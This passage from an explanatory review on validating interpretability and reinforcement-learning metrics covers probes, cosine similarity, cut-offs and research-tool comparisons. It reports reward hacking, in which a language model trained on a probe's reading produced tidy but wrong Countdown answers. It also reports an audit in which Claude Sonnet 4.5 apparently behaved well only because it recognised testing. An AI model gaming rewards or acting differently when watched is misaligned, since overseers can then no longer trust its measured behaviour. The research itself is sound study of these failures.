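*d*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *c*_R · (difference in reward) + *c*_T · (distance between what follows),

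and train the encoder so that distances between representations match it. Two pictures of the same robot pose in front of different backgrounds lead to the same rewards and the same futures. Their distance should be zero, and the encoder should learn to ignore the background.

Earlier papers mostly judged behavioral metric learning methods by return. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, argue that return can't show where a gain comes from, because the methods also include other training terms and ways of normalising the representation. They tested five methods and two baselines on 370 combinations of task and noise, and measured denoising directly. On their definition, a perfect encoder gives the same output for two observations that differ only in distraction, and different outputs for observations that differ in something relevant. The second condition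 is needed because an encoder that gives the same output for everything would satisfy the first.

They also trained the encoder with the metric term alone, so that no other part of the method could affect the result. In this setting, the metric term improved denoising only marginally. Of the five methods, SimSR had the best return and the best denoising on tasks where the agent receives numbers instead of pictures. Its success came largely from normalisation and from a term that trains the representation to predict its own next value. Someone who looked only at SimSR's return, or even only at its denoising, would have attributed that success to the metric term.

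This result is consistent with the theory, because the practical methods use distances that depend on how the agent currently behaves. If the agent acts differently in front of different backgrounds, the rewards and futures also differ, and the distance is no longer zero. The methods must also estimate the futures with a learned model, which adds error.

Luo and colleagues found that several distractions common in earlier work, including greyscale videos, barely made the tasks harder. An encoder that removes such a distraction can score only slightly higher than one that doesn't, so those tasks were a weak test of any claim about denoising.

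### Finding out whether the network uses the property

A network can acquire a property in training, and a probe can decode it, without the property affecting anything the network does. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he and two co-authors trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the models' representations.

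To test for use, someone has to change the representation and watch the behaviour. The simplest way is to remove the direction that the probe found:

**h**′ = **h** − (**w**·**h** / ‖**w**‖²) **w**.

With the earlier weights of 2 and −1 and activations of 0.9 and 0.4, **w**·**h** is 1.4 and ‖**w**‖² is 5, so the new activations are 0.34 and 0.68. The weighted sum is now zero, as it will be for every other input, so the probe can no longer distinguish up from down. The researcher then has the agent play using the altered layer. If the agent uses this direction to track the ball, it should miss the ball more often.

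One removal is usually not enough, because a newly trained probe may find the ball's direction elsewhere in the layer, so she repeats the procedure until linear probes fail. As a control, she should remove the same number of random directions from another copy of the agent, since an agent may play worse after any damage. Even after linear probes fail, a network could still hold the property in a nonlinear form.

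Experiments on language models give mixed evidence on whether a model uses the properties that a probe can detect. As Belinkov recounts, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a model's activations toward the correct number of the subject, singular or plural. The model then did better on sentences that test subject-verb agreement, which suggests that it uses the information the probe detects. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech by repeated projection and found that high probe accuracy for a property did not necessarily mean that removing it hurt performance much, so probe accuracy is a poor guide to how much a network depends on a property.

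### A similarity score that rose while accuracy fell

*Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) combines probes with a test of use to check cosine similarity, a metric that researchers also train on. The models it studies answer questions about pictures, and they produce a few intermediate vectors before answering. Training moves these vectors closer to an encoding of the relevant part of the picture. Researchers take high cosine similarity between the vectors and that encoding as a sign that the vectors contain the information the model needs to answer.

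Zhang and colleagues trained five variants of one model on the same data for the same number of steps. They measured accuracy on 191 multiple-choice questions about small details in cluttered scenes. They also trained a linear probe to predict the letter of the correct answer from an intermediate vector, and replaced these intermediate vectors with zeros while the model was answering.

| Variant | Cosine similarity to target | Questions correct | Probe accuracy at the vector | Change in accuracy when zeroed |
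|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.555 | 70.2% | 32.5% | −2.6 points |
| Noise added to the training inputs | 0.556 | 71.7% | 41.9% | −2.6 points |
| Similarity term removed partway | 0.464 | 69.6% | 33.0% | −1.1 points |
| Vectors trained in two stages | 0.777 | 57.1% | 35.6% | 0.0 points |
| Vectors trained in three stages | 0.769 | 57.1% | 34.6% | +2.1 points |

The staged variants raised the similarity by about 40% but lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points. They also did worse than the baseline on two other sets of questions, though by less than 2 points on one of them. Zeroing the vectors, adding noise to them or swapping in vectors from another question never changed accuracy by more than 4.2 points, or eight questions. So the models made little use of the vectors, regardless of how closely the vectors matched their targets.

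Zhang and colleagues emphasise the correlation of −0.94 between similarity and accuracy, but it depends on the gap between the two staged variants and the other three. Among those three, the correlation is +0.73. With so few models, neither figure supports a general rule that higher similarity makes a model worse. The staged variants also differ from the baseline in how the vectors are organised, but they are still good counterexamples to the assumption that raising similarity improves the answers.

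The paper gives chance for its probes as 25% because there are four letters, but the letters aren't equally common. "A" is correct for 71 of the 191 questions, so the baseline should be 37.2%, the score from always answering "A". Four of the five probes at the intermediate vector fall below that, and the fifth, at 41.9% with a standard error of 3.9 points, is not clearly above it. The higher baseline strengthens the conclusion that a linear probe can't recover the answer from the vectors.

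Their control task is less informative. They gave each question a random letter and retrained the probe, but each question occurs only once, so memorised letters don't help the probe on questions it hasn't seen. Even a probe that could memorise a great deal would stay near chance.

The probe also predicts only the letter of the correct option, which is narrower than the visual content the vectors are meant to carry. That letter depends on the order of the options, so a vector could represent an umbrella's colour perfectly without indicating whether "red" was option A or option C. To test whether closer similarity adds visual content, one would train the probe to predict the colour itself and compare the staged variants with the baseline.

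## Using a metric that has passed as a criterion

Suppose feature rank had passed every test described so far, so that in ten games plastic agents had a higher rank than equally trained rigid agents, and neither layer width nor the choice of screens explained the difference. The researcher may then use rank to judge agents in games and architectures like those she tested, in the direction she tested, and at a cut-off whose error rates she has measured. The cut-off may not carry over to a new setting, even if plastic agents still have the higher rank there. For instance, tanh networks tend to have a much higher srank than ReLU networks, so a cut-off that suits ReLU networks could let nearly every tanh network pass.

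### Choosing a cut-off

Suppose 95% of plastic agents and 10% of rigid ones score above her cut-off, as with the good metric in the Bayes' rule example. If half of all agents are plastic, about 90% of those that pass are plastic. If only 5% of 1,000 agents are plastic, about 48 plastic and 95 rigid agents pass, so only 33% of those that pass are plastic. Validation studies often use equal numbers of both kinds, so they can make a metric look more reliable than it will be where the property is rare.

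She can compensate by raising the cut-off. If the readings of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, a cut-off that only 1% of rigid agents exceed still lets 73% of plastic agents pass.

| Cut-off | Plastic agents that pass | Rigid agents that pass | Passes that are plastic, if half of all agents are | Passes that are plastic, if 5% of all agents are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
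| Lower | 95% | 10% | 90% | 33% |
| Higher | 73% | 1% | 99% | 79% |

Which cut-off is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If accepting a rigid agent does harm *A* and rejecting a plastic one does harm *R*, she should accept an agent only when the probability that it is plastic exceeds *A*/(*A* + *R*). When a wrong acceptance is nine times as harmful as a wrong rejection, that threshold is 90%. With 5% of agents plastic, even the agents that pass the higher cut-off are, on average, less than 90% likely to be plastic. But if she only wants to decide which agents to test directly, the lower cut-off works well, because she would test about 143 agents instead of 1,000 and miss only two or three of the 50 plastic ones.

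### Describing, selecting and optimising

The least demanding use of a metric is to describe a group of systems. If a researcher reports that one training method gives agents a higher average rank than another, random errors on individual agents largely cancel out in the averages. She still has to check that no nuisance factor differs between the methods.

Selecting among existing systems requires more of a metric, because an error on one agent can determine which one is chosen. The metric must correlate with the property in the right direction among the candidates, and the differences between candidates must exceed the noise. SCR and TPP failed at this, so Chanin advises SAE developers to drop them.

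Optimising a metric means changing the systems so that the reading rises, for instance by adding it to the reward. This works only if the change that raises the reading also raises the property, and comparing existing agents doesn't test that. For example, when Norton lowered a learning rate in Breakout, more units stayed alive, but the agents scored lower on average during training.

### Why optimisation can break the relation

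*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how a useful metric can fail when it is optimized. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt, and the metric gives 60% weight to an answer's true quality and 40% to a spurious feature.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Spurious feature | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
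| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

These numbers imply a correlation of 0.88 between reading and quality over the answers the model normally gives. The third answer has the highest reading and the lowest quality, but the model gives it too rarely to affect the correlation much. A validation sample of 50 answers would have a 36% chance of not including it.

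Now let the model generate several answers and keep the one with the highest reading.

| Answers generated | Average reading of the answer kept | Its average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Selecting answers by the metric improves quality at first, but more selection undoes the gain, because a longer search nearly always finds a bad answer with a high reading. The average reading rises throughout, so someone watching only the metric would see steady improvement. Training on the metric has the same effect as a very long search, because it makes answers with high readings more common, whatever caused those readings.

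*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats a definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues. They call a proxy correlated if it correlates with the true reward over the situations that a reference agent encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy produces an agent with a lower true reward than the reference agent. An optimised agent may encounter or create situations that the reference agent did not, and the correlation may not hold there.

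Training on a mechanism metric also changes the network whose activations the researcher measures, so she has to repeat the contrast on the optimised systems and measure the property directly during training.

### A probe that failed as a reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) put one probe to all three uses in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project for a Stanford course on reinforcement learning. They worked with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights, on an arithmetic game called Countdown. The model has to combine three or four numbers, using each exactly once, into an equation that gives a target number. A program checks every answer exactly, so correctness is defined independently of the probe.

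They first trained the model for 100 steps with the checker's verdict as the reward, which raised its accuracy on new problems from 29.0% to 55.0%. They then trained a linear probe on one layer's activations, taken when the model finishes reasoning, to predict whether the model's next answer would be right. On 406 new problems, the probe reached an AUC of 0.982. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed between 0.48 and 0.51, and random directions in the layer reached at most 0.74.

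The probe worked well for description and selection. Its average reading estimated the model's accuracy on the whole set to within 0.4 percentage points. Choosing the one of 16 attempts with the highest reading raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the model answered only if the reading exceeded 0.86, it answered about half of the problems and got 98.0% of those right. With a cut-off of 0.98, it answered about a third and got 99.2% of those right.

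Next, they used the probe's reading as the reward. The checker still recorded accuracy but no longer influenced training. They ran this training twice, starting once from the model they had already trained with the checker and once from its earlier version.

| Starting model | Average reading during training | Accuracy during training | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already trained with the checker | 0.45 → 0.99 | 57% → 32% | 55.0% → 23.6% |
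| Earlier version | 0.47 → 0.99 | 30% → 17% | 29.0% → 7.3% |

In the run from the checker-trained model, accuracy was still 58% after 20 steps, so a single early check would have found nothing wrong. By the end, the average reading was 0.991 and about two-thirds of the answers were wrong. Even if every right answer had a reading of 1, the wrong ones must have averaged at least 0.987, and at least 90% of them must have exceeded the old cut-off of 0.86. The probe's readings had become almost constant on the trained model.

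Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute this to the probe having partly learned to recognise a style of reasoning. They counted seven stock features, such as numbered steps and the phrase "step by step". In the checker-trained model, the count correlated +0.32 with correctness. After the run from the earlier version, every solution, right or wrong, had at least three of the features. In one case, the model needed to reach 25 and offered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84. As with the doctors in the translation example, style and correctness tended to occur together in the probe's training data.

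Style can't be the whole explanation, because a feature count that correlates only +0.32 with correctness could not by itself produce an AUROC of 0.982. The models in the two runs also reached high readings in different ways, one by learning to give many answers in a row and the other by learning to give one early. Rewriting wrong solutions in the favoured style could show whether style raises the original probe's readings.

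Their claim that training made the probe's direction causal has weaker support. Before the reward runs, pushing the activations along that direction changed accuracy no more than pushing them in a random direction. Afterwards, it raised accuracy by 8.3 points relative to a random direction at one of three strengths. With about a hundred problems per condition, that difference is about 1.4 standard errors, and at the greatest strength the difference was −5.2 points.

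They also tried to limit the probe's influence. In one run, they multiplied its reading by the checker's score, so a wrong answer could earn at most a tenth of the full reward. In another, the checker gave the reward, but the model learned only from the four of its eight attempts with the highest readings. Neither run collapsed, but the gains in accuracy (2.8 and 1.5 points) were not significant in the more careful analysis. Both methods also need a checker, and using a probe as a reward would be most tempting when no checker is available.

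The evidence comes from a course report on one small model, one task and one training algorithm, with a single reward run from each starting model. The probe worked about as well on a model three times the size (AUROC 0.974), but Yeung and Ramaswamy did not repeat the reward runs there. The falls in accuracy are too large to be noise in the test. They show that near-perfect separation doesn't make a metric safe to optimise, but not how often optimisation fails.

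### Whether the metric adds anything

A metric can track its property and still be redundant, because a measure that takes less effort may already supply the same information. To check, researchers can compare predictions made from that measure alone with predictions made from both.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran this comparison for tools that read a language model's activations. The study, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, uses a procedure called CHIVE. A target model answers each prompt 30 times. A second model looks for unexpected behaviour in the answers, then reruns the target on edited versions of the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the second model renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error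 occurred in 1 of 30.

Each edit gives a claim with a known answer, that the edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the change was at least 50 points, counted it as false if the change was at most 15, and excluded the rest. An AI agent read the transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Other agents had the transcript and could also make up to five calls to one of three tools. An activation oracle answers questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder lists the active latents with short labels. The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

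| Predicting model | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any model's predictions, and two made Gemini's worse. More tool calls did not help, and the result was the same with a second target model.

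In a subset of 952 claims, the natural-language autoencoder's output supported the proposed cause at least once for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. These clues predicted the right answer with an AUROC of 0.60, so they would pass a contrast. But the transcript alone scored 0.77 on the same claims, and adding the clues changed that score by 0.001.

The comparison favours the transcript in one respect, because the cause of each behaviour was visible in the prompt. In earlier studies, the same kinds of tools did help uncover quirks that researchers had trained into a model. In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic often uses such tools on questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a model knew it was concealing something. They write that their results neither validate nor invalidate those uses, and that people should treat causal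 claims based on the tools as suggestive only. That seems right, because the study is strong evidence that the tools add little when the transcript is informative, but it did not test cases in which a model hides the cause of its behaviour.

### How strict to be

Researchers disagree about how much validation to require before relying on a metric or tool. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that every interpretability paper with a causal claim should disclose its identification assumptions, meaning what must be true for the evidence to support the claim. In activation patching, for example, a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another and checks whether the behaviour changes. To conclude that those activations normally produce the behaviour, she must assume that the copying didn't switch on a pathway that is usually inactive.

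Lin and Liu's best argument is that the field keeps discovering such assumptions too late. After researchers had reported patching results, Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can produce the expected change even when the behaviour doesn't normally depend on the patched direction. Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one, after many researchers had treated SAE features as a model's basic units. A reader who had seen these assumptions listed could have questioned them earlier. Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and number the assumptions in the main text. For each core assumption, authors would also give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumption failed.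 Papers that report only associations would be exempt.

Lin and Liu's audit of how often papers do this is less convincing than their argument. Of ten papers, none had a section on identification assumptions, six discussed them partially and four not at all. But Lin and Liu chose the ten deliberately, and one person coded them. Even in a random sample, finding none in ten would be compatible with a true share of up to about 26%. They also report none in a larger audit of 30 papers, but its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract can't contain such a section, so the coders were almost certain to find none. They also judged that 19 to 26 of the 30 papers used a validation score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how disagreements were settled.

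*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, takes a more permissive view. It recommends that researchers explore freely for a limited period (the team aims for about two weeks) and then look for a practical task on which to validate what they found. If they can't find one, they should usually move on. An unvalidated metric is acceptable during the exploration because researchers use it only to choose what to look at next, and a false lead wastes days of work rather than producing a wrong conclusion.

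The team also judges tools by their results on such tasks instead of by internal scores, and its own experience supports this. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on scores such as how closely they reconstruct activations, and felt that it learned little about whether they were useful. It learned more from practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that probes built on SAEs would work better on unfamiliar data, and tests showed that this was mostly false.

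Its main success story is an audit at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from its activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The team acknowledges that it is hard to verify that such a change comes from reduced awareness and not from a side effect of the intervention.

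Tasks can also mislead in the same way as metrics. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, and *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of its post, identifies this as the main risk of the approach. Exploration also needs a comparison with simpler methods. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which an activation-reading tool had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and gave two language models only a description of each behaviour. The models' first three guesses included the same cause in at least 60% of attempts.

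Both sides would allow the Countdown probe to be used for choosing among 16 attempts. The permissive view accepts its success at that task as sufficient, whatever the probe responds to, and Lin and Liu's rules require only an association for selection. Using the probe as a reward assumes that whatever raises its reading also makes answers more likely to be right. Writing that assumption down might have prompted someone to test it on tidy but wrong solutions. A practical test would also have caught the failure, but only if it had used the training run itself as the task.

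### What to report

Anyone who proposes a metric as a criterion can cover the essentials in seven entries, filled in here for the Countdown probe.

| Entry | Countdown probe |
|---|---|
| Property | Whether the model's next answer is right, according to the checker |
| Contrast | Right and wrong answers to 406 new problems |
| Direction | Higher reading for right answers |
| Separation | AUROC of 0.982 |
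| Run-to-run spread | Unknown, with one trained model at each of two sizes |
| Nuisance factors tested | Shuffled labels, random directions and other positions in the text; style of reasoning only after the failure |
| Range of use | Estimating accuracy and choosing among answers in Countdown, with new error rates for each cut-off if the share of right answers or the model changes; not as a reward |
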